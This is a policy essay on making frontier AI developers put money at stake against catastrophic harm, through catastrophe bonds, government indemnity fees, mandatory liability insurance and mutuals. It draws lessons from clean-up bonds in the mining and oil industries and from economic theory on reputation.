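In AI Frontiers, Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil proposed a similar bond for much larger disasters, such as an AI-run cyberattack on the power grid. (According to the author page AI Frontiers' *Daniel Reti*, Reti runs Exona Lab, a startup that quantifies AI risk, so he might profit from such a market.) The developer would issue the bond through a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that holds the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a regular coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the vehicle would release some or all of the money to fund payouts.

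The coupon would be a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on the developer's safety practices. To set the surcharge, an industry consortium or standards body would maintain a Catastrophic Risk Index, a score for each developer based on independent assessments. Developers would have to disclose their risk measurements and accept outside audits, because investors would not otherwise know what they were buying.

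Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose an average of 2 per cent of their money a year. On top of that, investors want extra pay for taking the risk. Past catastrophe bonds have paid roughly two to five times the expected loss, with the higher multiples for new or poorly understood dangers, so Reti and Weil assume four to six times for AI:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

They think a leading developer might pay about $10 million a year, since such companies already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. Five developers would together pay $50 million a year, which would support about $350 million of cover at a 14 per cent coupon, or $500 million at 10 per cent.

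This would cover little of the damage from a catastrophe. It would not even have paid for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which the company's insurance didn't fully cover either, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) puts the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion and insurers' losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at $32.5 billion.

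| Event | Cost | Share that $500 million would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 33% |
| NotPetya | $10 billion | 5% |
| Insurers' losses from 11 September | $32.5 billion | 1.5% |
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 0.4% |
| Coronavirus pandemic, United States only | $16 trillion | 0.003% |

If the cover were split equally, each developer would get at most $100 million, or 0.01 per cent of the value of a trillion-dollar company. AI Frontiers presents the figure as a minimum and suggests that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. At $5 billion, it would pay for half the damage from another cyberattack on the scale of NotPetya.

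Investors may also be harder to attract than they are for hurricane bonds. A hurricane in Florida has little effect on the stock market, whereas an AI catastrophe would probably send technology shares down just as bondholders lost their principal. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares. They add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. It might only mean that investors can't judge the risk. Tomei and colleagues think that society-wide AI incidents may prompt a market in such bonds, which would be too late for the first victims.

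### Would a higher coupon change a developer's mind?

Suppose a developer has $100 million of catastrophe cover and could save $200 million by skipping a round of tests. Skipping them would raise the yearly chance of a payout from 2 to 4 per cent. If investors found out at once and kept to the same multiples, the coupon would rise by 10 to 14 percentage points, or $10 million to $14 million a year, so the developer would skip the tests.

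With $1.4 billion to $2 billion of cover, the bond's higher coupon would cancel the saving from the shortcut within a year. That cover is far smaller than the $20 billion deposit needed to deter the same shortcut when only half of all failures lead to forfeiture. Investors who charge five to seven times the expected loss make extra risk very expensive, and they charge before anything has gone wrong. So a bond can in principle make a developer more careful even though the developer never loses the principal.

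But that depends on investors finding out. If they don't, the coupon stays the same and the bond makes skipping the tests more attractive, because investors will cover up to $100 million of harm that the developer might otherwise have had to pay for. The added risk then costs investors an average of $2 million a year and the developer nothing. In his work on liability insurance, Shavell warns of the same problem when insurers can't observe their clients' precautions.

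Timing is also a problem. Catastrophe bonds typically run for three to five years, and Papyshev and colleagues model a return that investors fix when they buy. After the sale, the developer has no reason to worry about the price until it wants to issue another bond. Reti and Weil's floating surcharge can change after the sale, but only when somebody updates the index. If assessors visit every January, a developer that skips a test in February and releases the model in March pays the old rate for most of a year, which may be long enough to win the customers it was racing for. The index would work better if every major training run and release required a new assessment.

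A developer could also respond to a higher coupon by buying less cover. Without a required minimum, the riskiest developers would have the most reason to drop out. Reti and Weil mention that regulators could make a minimum amount of cover a condition of a licence.

### A government indemnity with a risk-based fee

Trout's 2024 proposal relies on the government, rather than private investors, to cover the largest harms. The government would indemnify developers, paying for disasters they caused, and charge them a fee for each training run. Developers would have to take part if their models exceeded a set level of effective compute, which is the number of computing operations adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Taxpayers would bear the loss after a disaster, but Trout argues that they are already exposed because a government can't credibly promise to abandon the victims or let a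 critical industry collapse.

The fee is a tax on risk rather than a stake, because the developer never gets it back. Its advantage is that it can make a developer pay for possible harm greater than the company's value. Without the fee, a company worth $1 trillion would skip a $200 million safeguard that makes a $16 trillion catastrophe 0.01 percentage points less likely, because the safeguard would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $100 million. If the fee equalled the expected harm, the safeguard would cut the fee by $1.6 billion, and the company would buy it.

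The probabilities are hard to estimate. The fee for a $16 trillion catastrophe would be $160 million if the chance were 1 in 100,000 and $1.6 billion if it were 1 in 10,000, and there is no history of such disasters to show which is closer. Trout proposes that a government agency estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, then survey experts every year or so about how likely it is. The experts would include the developers, who know things about their models that outsiders don't. Developers could report what their private information implies about the risk without revealing the information itself.

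Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that the behavioural scientist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, to get honest answers. Respondents give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. An answer earns a reward if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose respondents predict that 20 per cent of the group will put the chance of a certain disaster above 1 in 10,000, and 35 per cent actually do. In a simplified version of the scoring, each of the 35 per cent scores log(35/20), or about 0.56, while everyone else scores log(65/80), or about −0.21.

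This favours honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will tend to expect more agreement than the rest of the group does, which makes them think that answer will be surprisingly common. Giving it is then their best strategy, provided that most other people also answer honestly.

Developers would still be tempted to give low estimates to reduce their fees. Trout proposes either making the rewards for honesty much larger or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Under the second remedy, developers could still keep fees down by all agreeing to lie, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its competitors' fees. A developer might also exaggerate the risks of rivals' models for the same reason, so it matters that Trout wants independent experts to make up the vast majority of respondents.

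Honest answers can also be wrong. If most experts share a mistaken belief, the method still rewards them for reporting it, and no catastrophe has yet occurred to correct them. Trout calls for more empirical research on the method before anyone relies on it.

The fee also has to reflect what each developer does. Trout criticizes the American government's indemnity for nuclear power because it based fees on a plant's maximum output, so the only precaution it could have encouraged was building a smaller plant. An AI fee based on compute alone would have the same fault. The survey would need to cover particular developers and their safeguards, and even then a developer that improved its precautions might wait a year for the next survey. Once a developer had paid the fee for a training run, the scheme would give it little further reason to be careful with the finished model, since it could not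 get the fee back and the government would pay for any disaster.

### Spending the fees on safety research

Each developer that funds safety research also helps its rivals, who can read the results for free. All of them therefore spend too little on it. Trout would use the fees to help with this through quadratic financing, a method of matching private contributions with public money. Developers choose which research projects to support, and the government tops up each project to a total of

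(√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)²

where each c is one developer's contribution. If one developer gives a project $4 million, the project gets $4 million and no public money. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. Public money thus goes mostly to research that several developers think would reduce their risks. The same formula rewards a developer that disguises itself as four contributors, so the scheme would need checks against fraud and against developers who agree to fund each other's projects.

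### Insurers with something to lose

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would require developers to carry liability insurance, as nearly every American state requires of drivers. His reason is that an insurer that misjudges a dangerous model has to pay the claims, while an auditor that approves one may lose some of its reputation. One of his precedents is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they needed to know which electrical equipment was likely to cause fires in the buildings they covered.

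Annual insurance policies would also adjust to changes in risk faster than a multi-year bond. Weil proposes that the insurer reassess a developer whenever its activities change significantly, such as when it begins a new frontier training run or releases a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run the model).

Insurers have more reason to inspect carefully when they could lose more. If a policy pays at most $50 million, an inspection that lowers the chance of a full claim by 1 percentage point saves the insurer an average of $500,000 a year, so the insurer won't spend more than that on it. With a $1 billion limit, the same inspection would be worth $10 million. Under the $50 million policy, the insurer pays the same amount whether an accident costs $100 million or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to prevent the larger loss in particular. Weil accepts that premiums won't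 reflect the most extreme risks, so he would keep public oversight of those risks, require insurers to publish their risk assessments, and hold them liable for false ones.

Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm when clients were taking too little care to begin with, despite the usual objection of moral hazard, the tendency of people with cover to take less care. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) but finished the underlying research before joining it. An insurer that covers a whole street considers the risk that a fire will spread between houses, which each homeowner ignores. Trout thinks AI companies are like those homeowners, because they are racing each other and would not bear all the losses from a disaster.

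Trout also offers some evidence that insurers can price rare disasters with little data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time contained an estimate of once every 20,000 years. This is a single case, though, and reactors did not change every few months as AI models do.

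Writing for LawAI, however, the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff argue that liability insurers are unlikely to model many AI risks accurately or to get their clients to reduce them. Their main evidence comes from cyber insurance. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), they found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransom payments.

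Trout responds that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan their clients' systems continuously and require certain protections. Trout also argues that even crude premiums, based on factors such as company size, would discourage developers from doing too much too fast. That seems plausible, but a premium based on size would reward a developer for doing less, not for doing the same work more safely.

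### The insurance market in 2026

Frontier developers can't buy nearly as much insurance as they would need. OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to a report cited by CSIS, whose research was sponsored by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification of AI systems. Specialist insurers such as Armilla AI and AIUC offer $25 million to $50 million per customer. Sellers reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus in October 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity.

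Ordinary business insurance is also becoming less useful against AI failures. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) describes such exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies. The exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI. Except for some intellectual property claims, OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid in the previous twelve months. A customer whose insurer has excluded AI may therefore bear most of the loss when the model fails, though it had no say in how OpenAI tested the model.

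GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI insurance policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates on standards, incident data and monitoring. It suggests that developers may need other arrangements for catastrophes, including catastrophe bonds and a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders).

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual that would put developers' money at risk collectively. It would also enforce standards, organize peer reviews of incidents and pool spending on safety research. Members would have a reason to watch each other because one company's failure would cost them all. One company's failure would also cost the others under the shared liability that Friedman (2025) proposes.

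A large developer could instead insure itself through a subsidiary, called a captive. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored this. A captive comes closer to a real stake than most of the schemes above, because the parent supplies the capital and loses it when the captive pays a claim. But the parent controls the captive, and Trout points out that such an insurer isn't independent enough to act as a check on the company.

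### Making developers prove they can pay

A search for bills from 2025 and 2026 found none that would require AI developers to deposit money, buy insurance or otherwise prove they could pay for the harm they cause. The search may have missed some, but CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

Even the most ambitious model bill on liability, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would not require developers to have enough money to pay claims, or to prove that they have it. If several developers had contributed to a harmful model, victims could recover the whole amount from any one of them. A developer could not use a contract to make its customers pay instead, and if it had released a model's weights, it would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes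 for five years.

The Trump administration also embraced liability in October 2026 as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to lead to conflicts over who pays.

Weil's mandatory insurance proposal comes closest to a proof-of-funds requirement. He notes that drivers, contractors and nuclear operators already have to show they can pay for the harm they risk. Adding the requirement to the federal FRONTIER Act bill would take an amendment. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has also called for mandatory liability insurance on the nuclear model. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a related scheme with three layers. It cites a report in which AIUC and others suggest about $500 million of private cover in the first layer, an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions of dollars in the second, and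 federal money in the third.

If Congress did demand proof, the kind it accepted would affect whose money was at risk. An insurance policy would put the insurer's money at risk, while the developer would risk only its deductible and higher premiums later. A captive insurer with enough capital would tie up the developer's own money. A certificate of self-insurance, which California has accepted from companies testing driverless cars, might require a developer to show only that it is wealthy today.

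## Have safety bonds worked in mining, oil and other industries?

American regulators have required clean-up bonds from mining and oil companies for about a century, mainly because a large clean-up bill comes due just as a mine or well stops earning money, and the owner may prefer to abandon the site than pay. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* identifies West Virginia's 1939 law on strip mining as the first statute of its kind. A company had to post cash or a surety bond for each acre it mined, and forfeited the bond if it failed to restore the land.

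### Depositing the cost of the worst case

Clean-up bonds cover expected damage, but economists have also proposed bonds for damage that might never happen. Charles Perrings described the idea in 1989, and Robert Costanza and Perrings developed it a year later in *A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management*. Under their scheme, a firm that wants to do something with uncertain effects, such as using a new chemical, first deposits the cost of the worst damage that seems possible given current knowledge. The deposit earns interest for the firm, which gets money back as it shows that the worst case hasn't happened or would cost less than feared. If damage occurs, the authority spends the deposit on repairs and compensation.

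Setting the bond at the worst-case cost puts the burden of proof on the firm and gives it a reason to pay for research. Suppose the worst case would cost $100 million, and the firm could earn 5 percentage points more by investing that money in its own business than it earns on the bond. The bond then costs it $5 million a year. If a study convinces the authority that the worst case is really $40 million, the firm gets $60 million back and saves $3 million a year. Because the firm gains from a lower estimate, the authority needs its own experts to check the study.

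Jason Shogren, Joseph Herriges and Ramu Govindasamy describe the difficulties with such bonds in *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (1993). A firm can still cut corners where the authority can't see it. Many firms can't raise the worst-case cost in cash, and the less anyone knows about a danger, the higher that cost will be. The law may also restrict the contract, as when courts refuse to enforce penalties far above the actual loss. Governments have rarely demanded the worst-case sum in cash. They have asked for much less, or accepted a surety's guarantee or the company's own promise instead.

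### Texas makes every oil producer post a bond

The best evidence on the effects of bonds comes from Texas, which imposed a bond requirement on thousands of oil and gas producers within a year. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to study how they responded.

Most of these producers were tiny, and four in five took in less than about $1 million a year. A firm that size could pump a well until it ran dry, leave it unplugged and escape the cleanup bill through bankruptcy. Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), which contains an earlier version of the study, reports that producers with a good record could pay $100 a year instead of posting a bond, and that producers chose this option in 76 per cent of licence renewals between 1992 and 2001. In 2001 and 2002, the state failed to collect about two-thirds of the penalties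 it imposed for breaking oil and gas rules, most often because the company was out of business and had no assets.

A law passed in June 2001 ended the $100 option. From March 2002, each producer had to post a bond when it next renewed its annual licence. The bond was either $2 per foot of well depth or a flat sum of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for larger operators. About 97 per cent of bonded producers bought a guarantee instead of depositing their own assets. The guarantee typically cost 1 to 2.5 per cent of the bond's value a year, but a firm with weak finances or a poor safety record could pay 15 per cent. A $25,000 bond might cost a safe firm $500 a year and a risky one $3,750, and the guarantor might also ask the risky firm for collateral.

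The staggered start gave Boomhower a good natural experiment because the state assigned the renewal months. A firm that renewed in March 2002 needed a bond eleven months before one that renewed the following February, for reasons unrelated to how either firm drilled. Boomhower measured departures by comparing firms due for renewal just before and just after the start, and measured output by comparing firms that already had a bond in a given month with firms that didn't yet need one.

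Many small producers gave up. Boomhower estimates that the bond raised the share of firms leaving the industry by about 5 to 7 percentage points, from a normal rate of around 10 per cent. The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* breaks departures down by size of firm, in years that run from March to February:

| Firms, by output | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002, as the bond came in | Left in 2003 |
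|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All firms | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Among firms that stayed, the smallest four-fifths cut their output by about 5 per cent on average. The largest fifth, which produced most of the oil and gas, carried on as before.

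Pollution also fell. Departing firms abandoned about 3 unplugged wells a month after the requirement took effect, down from about 16. The number they abandoned per lease they had operated fell by 65 per cent. Violations of the rules on protecting water and plugging inactive wells fell by about 25 per cent. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active rigs.

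### More careful firms or fewer careless ones

A bond can reduce pollution by making firms more careful or by driving careless firms out. Both seem to have happened in Texas. The firms that left during the first year had 42 per cent more violations per well than the firms that stayed. About 22 per cent of the firms that left faced plugging costs of more than twice their annual revenue, compared with 9.5 per cent of those that stayed.

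But the firms' departures don't account for most of the improvement. In the 2015 version, which has slightly different totals, violations per well fell by 19 per cent across all firms and by 16 per cent among firms that operated throughout.

Those firms had mostly paid a small premium for somebody else's guarantee rather than depositing $25,000 of their own. They may have worried that the surety would pursue them for anything it paid out. They probably also worried that a bad record would make the next guarantee, which they needed to renew their licence, expensive or impossible to get. If so, much of the incentive that economists usually expect the deposit to provide came from the threat of losing the whole business.

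The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on departures because it mostly compares Texas before and after the law. Boomhower noted in 2015 that the fall in violations was hard to distinguish by eye from a gradual decline. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that, in the published results, violations fell noticeably among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones. This pattern is more reassuring because it is what a bond should produce if large firms could already pay for their mistakes.

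The fall in blowouts, by contrast, looks too large for the bond to explain alone. Before the law, the small firms that produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas accounted for only about 40 per cent of blowouts, so eliminating all of their blowouts would have cut the total by only that much. Using Louisiana as a comparison lowers the estimated fall from 69 to 51 per cent, which is still too large. The result for abandoned wells is easier to believe, because small firms were responsible for almost all of them and the estimate barely changes when Boomhower adds the Louisiana comparison.

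The bond also did not solve the state's problem with abandoned wells. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that nearly 8,900 inactive wells in Texas had no established owner because the company was bankrupt or no longer existed. Under the 2002 schedule, an operator with 100 wells had to post only $2,500 a well, but over the following decade the state spent about $23,000 to plug and clean up each abandoned well.

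### Why governments set bonds too low

The federal government has asked for even less. The Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land to oil and gas companies, raised its minimum bonds in 2024 for the first time in more than 60 years. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026), a fact sheet from an advocacy group that supports the increase, compares the minimums with the likely cost of the work:

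| What the bond covers | Minimum before 2024 | Minimum under the 2024 rule | Average clean-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | $10,000 | $150,000 | $994,000 |
| All of an operator's wells in one state | $25,000 | $500,000 | $4,686,000 |

A few very large operators pull these averages up. The median clean-up cost under a statewide bond is $497,000, so the 2024 minimum would just cover a typical operator's wells but only about a tenth of the average cost. The shortfall was much worse before the increase. In 2019, the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that 84 per cent of the bonds linked to wells in the bureau's data were probably too small to clean up all the wells they covered. The average bond that year was $2,122 a well, compared with an average clean-up cost of about $71,000.

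Inflation explains part of the gap. The bureau set the $25,000 minimum in 1951, when it was worth about $310,000 in today's money, and never adjusted it. Companies also began to drill deeper wells, which cost more to plug. The minimum also didn't depend on how many wells a company had, so a company with 100 wells in a state could post the same $25,000 as one with 10.

Officials could have asked for more at any time, but they accepted the minimum for 82 per cent of bonds. One likely reason is that operators complain about a bigger bond immediately, whereas taxpayers may not pay for a small one until decades later, when the official who accepted it has retired. States have done little better. *Managing Environmental Liability* finds that bond requirements are too low to cover the cost of plugging abandoned wells in 11 of the 13 states it examines.

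The federal increase may not last. Operators had until June 2026 to bring their statewide bonds up to the new minimum. On 22 June, the Interior Department announced plans to reverse the increase (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior announces eased requirements for public lands oil drilling*). Its proposed rule would restore the old minimums of $10,000 and $25,000. The rule was still a proposal in late August, when *Interior’s oil rule changes silence landowners, put land at risk, groups say* (KFGO, 2026) described protests against it by landowners and others.

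Taxpayers for Common Sense estimates that the old minimums would leave $6.2 billion of clean-up costs uncovered. Taxpayers would owe the full amount only if every operator failed to clean up its wells.

A fixed bond amount for AI developers would probably become outdated much faster than the oil bonds did, because the cost of training a leading model and the harm it could do may both change greatly within a few years. Legislators could tie the bond to spending on computing power or revise it for each new model, but they would still need officials willing to ask for the full amount.

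### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Coal regulators often set more realistic sums but let the largest companies provide no money. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires coal companies to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine, but it lets states accept self-bonds from financially strong companies. One way to qualify was to have at least $10 million in net worth and acceptable ratios of debts to assets. Large companies liked self-bonds because they didn't have to pay a surety.

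Then coal prices fell. In May 2015, Wyoming told Alpha Natural Resources that it no longer qualified for self-bonding and had 90 days to replace the guarantees. Alpha filed for bankruptcy in August, before the deadline. Arch Coal filed in January 2016, and Peabody Energy, the largest American coal producer, filed in April.

The three companies had self-bonded more than $2 billion of clean-up nationwide, about $1.6 billion of it in Wyoming. During the bankruptcies, Wyoming settled for priority claims worth about $260 million, or 16 per cent of what the companies had promised there. The state could have tried to close the mines until it got proper bonds, but that would have cut off the income the companies needed for the clean-up.

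Taxpayers were mostly lucky, because the mines kept operating. As the companies emerged from bankruptcy, they or their successors replaced the Wyoming self-bonds with sureties or other collateral. If coal prices had stayed low enough to close the mines for good, the state would have been left with large unrestored pits and claims against companies that had no money.

Alpha's creditors moved its two Wyoming mines into a new company, Contura, which sold them in 2017 to a smaller company, Blackjewel. Blackjewel went bankrupt in July 2019 and abruptly stopped work. The permits were still in Contura's name, so Contura still had the clean-up obligations, and it agreed to pay another company about $90 million to take over the mines.

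Oil companies pass on clean-up duties in a similar way. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that wells with little revenue were especially likely to be sold to lower-revenue firms. The wells produced similar amounts after the sale but were less likely to be plugged. An AI developer could likewise sell an ageing model to a company with few assets, so a regulator should keep the seller's bond until the buyer has posted one.

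### Staking a developer's own shares

An AI developer short of cash might offer its shares as a stake. They would be easy to pledge and, for a leading developer, worth a great deal, but like a self-bond they can lose their value when the company fails. Peabody's shares were worth nearly $20 billion in 2011, enough to cover all of its clean-up obligations, but less than $50 million just before its bankruptcy, when the states needed the money.

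An AI developer's shares could fall within days. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion pledges shares worth $20 billion, and its model then causes a disaster that wipes out 80 per cent of the company's value. The victims would get shares worth $4 billion, and perhaps nothing if their lawsuits bankrupt the company. The pledge also deters less than its original value suggests. If skipping a safeguard raises the chance of such a disaster, and of forfeiture after it, by 1 percentage point, the pledge adds $40 million to the developer's expected losses. A $20 billion deposit of government bonds would add $200 million.

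The owners have a reason to avoid the disaster, because it would destroy $800 billion of their wealth. But they would lose most of that even if the company had pledged no shares.

Shares work better as a stake when a developer forfeits them for breaking a promise. If an auditor finds that the developer skipped a test but nobody has been hurt, the share price may drop only a little, so the forfeited shares will still be worth something. The regulator should sell them quickly, because while it holds them it owns part of a company it regulates and profits when the share price rises.

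Requiring the company to add more shares as the price falls wouldn't help much in a crisis. Wyoming asked Alpha for better security when Alpha was least able to provide it. A guarantee from another company would be safer, as long as the guarantor didn't also depend on AI. A cloud provider that had invested heavily in the developer might fail in the same crash, and so might a mutual insurer owned by AI companies. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* warns of this problem in fossil fuels, where a move to renewable energy could bankrupt the companies responsible for the clean-up and destroy their financial guarantees.

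That article recommends holding back part of the profits from mining or drilling until the operator has restored the land. In an AI version, the developer could put a share of each model's revenue into government bonds. The money would keep its value in an AI crash, and the developer wouldn't have to raise the full amount before release. But the fund would hold almost nothing in the first weeks after release, when nobody yet knows how the public will use the model.

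### How AI differs from an oil well

Shogren and colleagues also described the conditions in which bonds work best. Oil wells meet most of them, and frontier AI meets few:

| Bonds work best when | Plugging an oil well | Harm from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| People know what the damage would cost | About $71,000 on average | Anything from nothing to trillions of dollars |
| The authority can detect a failure | An inspector can visit the well | Outsiders may not know what a model did or why |
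| Few parties could be responsible | Often one operator, though wells change hands | Few leading developers, but many users |
| The bond has a clear end date | When the operator has restored the site | No obvious date while copies of the model exist |
| The damage is reversible | Mostly, except for some polluted groundwater | Not after mass deaths or a loss of control |
| The bond is fairly small | Thousands to millions of dollars | Possibly billions |

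The cost of plugging a well is only roughly predictable, and the GAO has found costs from $3,069 to $603,000. But a regulator can estimate the cost for a given well from its depth and location, and everyone agrees what a plugged well looks like. Nobody can make a similar estimate for an AI system that might help a terrorist or deceive its developer, and there is no similar agreement on what fixing one would look like.

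Deciding when to return the money would be just as hard. Under Costanza and Perrings's scheme, the firm recovers its deposit by showing that the harm didn't occur. An AI developer could show that its model had caused no catastrophe so far, but the model might still cause one next year. The closest equivalent to plugging a well would be deleting the model's weights. An inspector could watch the company delete one copy without learning whether another existed. If the company had published the weights, it couldn't retrieve them.

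A mining company knows from the start that it will have to restore the land, however carefully it digs. Most AI harms, by contrast, would be more like accidents, which may never happen and which care makes less likely. The record of clean-up bonds is therefore better evidence of whether companies pay a predictable bill than of whether they avoid disasters.

Underground fuel tanks are a closer match for AI, because a leak is an accident. Boomhower cites a study by Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), which found that leaks declined in seven states after tank owners had to buy private insurance. The study used statewide totals, so it can't show which owners became more careful. Insurers could also estimate the risk from many tanks and past leaks, whereas an AI surety would have only a handful of developers and no past catastrophes to learn from.

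The Texas results also came almost entirely from small firms. Leading AI developers are closer in wealth to the large oil producers, which the bond hardly affected. A similar bond might matter more for a small company that releases a powerful model, though it could also drive that company out of the market.

*A Market Approach to Regulating the Energy Revolution* (Dana and Wiseman, 2015) considers both bonds and insurance for fracking, which has predictable costs as well as uncertain dangers. A reply is titled *Bond What You Know and Insure What You Don't*. In AI, the costs regulators know are mostly those of particular precautions. A developer could post a bond to guarantee that an outside auditor will finish testing a model before release, or that it will keep paying for security after it stops selling the model. If the developer failed to pay, the regulator could use the money to hire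 the auditor or security firm itself, much as a state uses an oil company's bond to plug a well.

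## Can a company's reputation hold it to its safety promises?

A company puts its reputation at risk whenever it makes a public promise, whereas a bond requires a law or a contract. Until states began to pass laws on frontier AI, developers had little besides their reputations to hold them to their safety frameworks.

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives the classic economic account of how this stake works. Klein and Leffler imagined a market without courts, where a firm can sell poor goods at the price of good ones because customers can't judge quality before they buy. But once the firm cheats one customer, they all find out and never trust it again. The firm's managers care only about money.

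Even such well-informed customers can't keep the firm honest if competition has pushed the price of good products down to what they cost to make. The firm then earns nothing extra by being honest, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. They have to pay it a premium, which Klein and Leffler liken to protection money. If the firm can cheat for one year before everyone finds out, it will stay honest as long as

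cheating profit / honest profit < (1 + r) / r

The cheating profit is what the firm would make in that year, the honest profit is what it would make every year by keeping its word, and r is the interest rate. At 5 per cent, the right-hand side is 21, so a firm that makes $100 million a year honestly would refuse to cheat for less than $2.1 billion. If its managers were impatient and used a rate of 25 per cent, they would cheat for anything above $500 million.

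Klein and Leffler also explain why firms that depend on trust spend money on expensive signs, advertising and carpets cut to fit one particular shop. These lose most of their value if customers leave, so they work like collateral, whereas equipment the firm could easily resell does not. By this logic, an AI developer's brand is a good guarantee that it will behave well, but its chips are a poor one because it could rent them out after a scandal.

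### What the theory needs

Reputation can hold a company to its safety promises only if customers notice when it breaks them. They can tell within minutes whether a model writes working code, but not whether its developer spent two months checking that it won't help anyone make a weapon. At 5 per cent interest, a profit of $100 million a year from keeping those promises is worth $2 billion today. If customers discover a skipped safeguard only one time in twenty, and discovery ends those profits, the expected loss from skipping it is $100 million, which wouldn't deter a developer that could save $200 million.

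People also have to know which company to blame. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers can't tell which firm made a product, bad quality hurts the whole industry and the firm responsible bears only part of the loss. If criminals attack a hospital using a model that nobody can identify, every developer's reputation may suffer slightly.

Customers who notice a failure and know which developer caused it still need another developer to switch to. A business that has built its software around one developer's models may need months to switch, and it has little reason to do so if it thinks the other developers are just as careless.

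The theory also applies only if the firm has a long future. If everyone knows when a firm will close, no premium can keep it honest in its last year. Customers won't trust it then, so it has nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. A firm can still stay honest if it will close one day but nobody knows when. A firm that expects to grow needs a smaller premium, because it has more future business to protect. This should help with AI developers, most of which expect to grow fast. But managers who believe that one company will soon pull permanently ahead have less reason to protect their reputation, because the winner might not need anyone's trust and the losers might not have any customers.

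### Which victims matter to a company's reputation

Economists estimate reputational penalties from share prices. When news of misconduct comes out, they calculate how much further the company's shares fell than market movements would explain. They then subtract fines and compensation, and treat the rest as lost reputation. If a company worth £10 billion loses an unexplained 2 per cent of its value, or £200 million, and has to pay £30 million in fines and compensation, its estimated reputational loss is £170 million.

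This method suggests that polluters lose very little reputation. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost value when news of a violation came out, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. The study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured share prices over two days around the first press report, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. First reports of an allegation cut the company's value by an average of 1.69 per cent.

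Karpoff and colleagues had figures for fines or damages in 148 cases. The average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average cost of cleanup or legal compliance was $93.6 million. When they excluded cases that the press first reported at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss in share value, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Shares fell further when the eventual fine was larger, but the type of environmental harm made no clear difference.

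Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Share prices fell less than in the earlier sample, even though that sample ended before social media and before most investors paid attention to companies' environmental records.

Reputation accounts for much more of a firm's losses after fraud than after pollution, probably because fraud hurts people who do business with the firm, while pollution mostly hurts people who don't. Mirova reports that earlier work by the same researchers attributed more than 90 per cent of fraudulent firms' losses to reputational damage.

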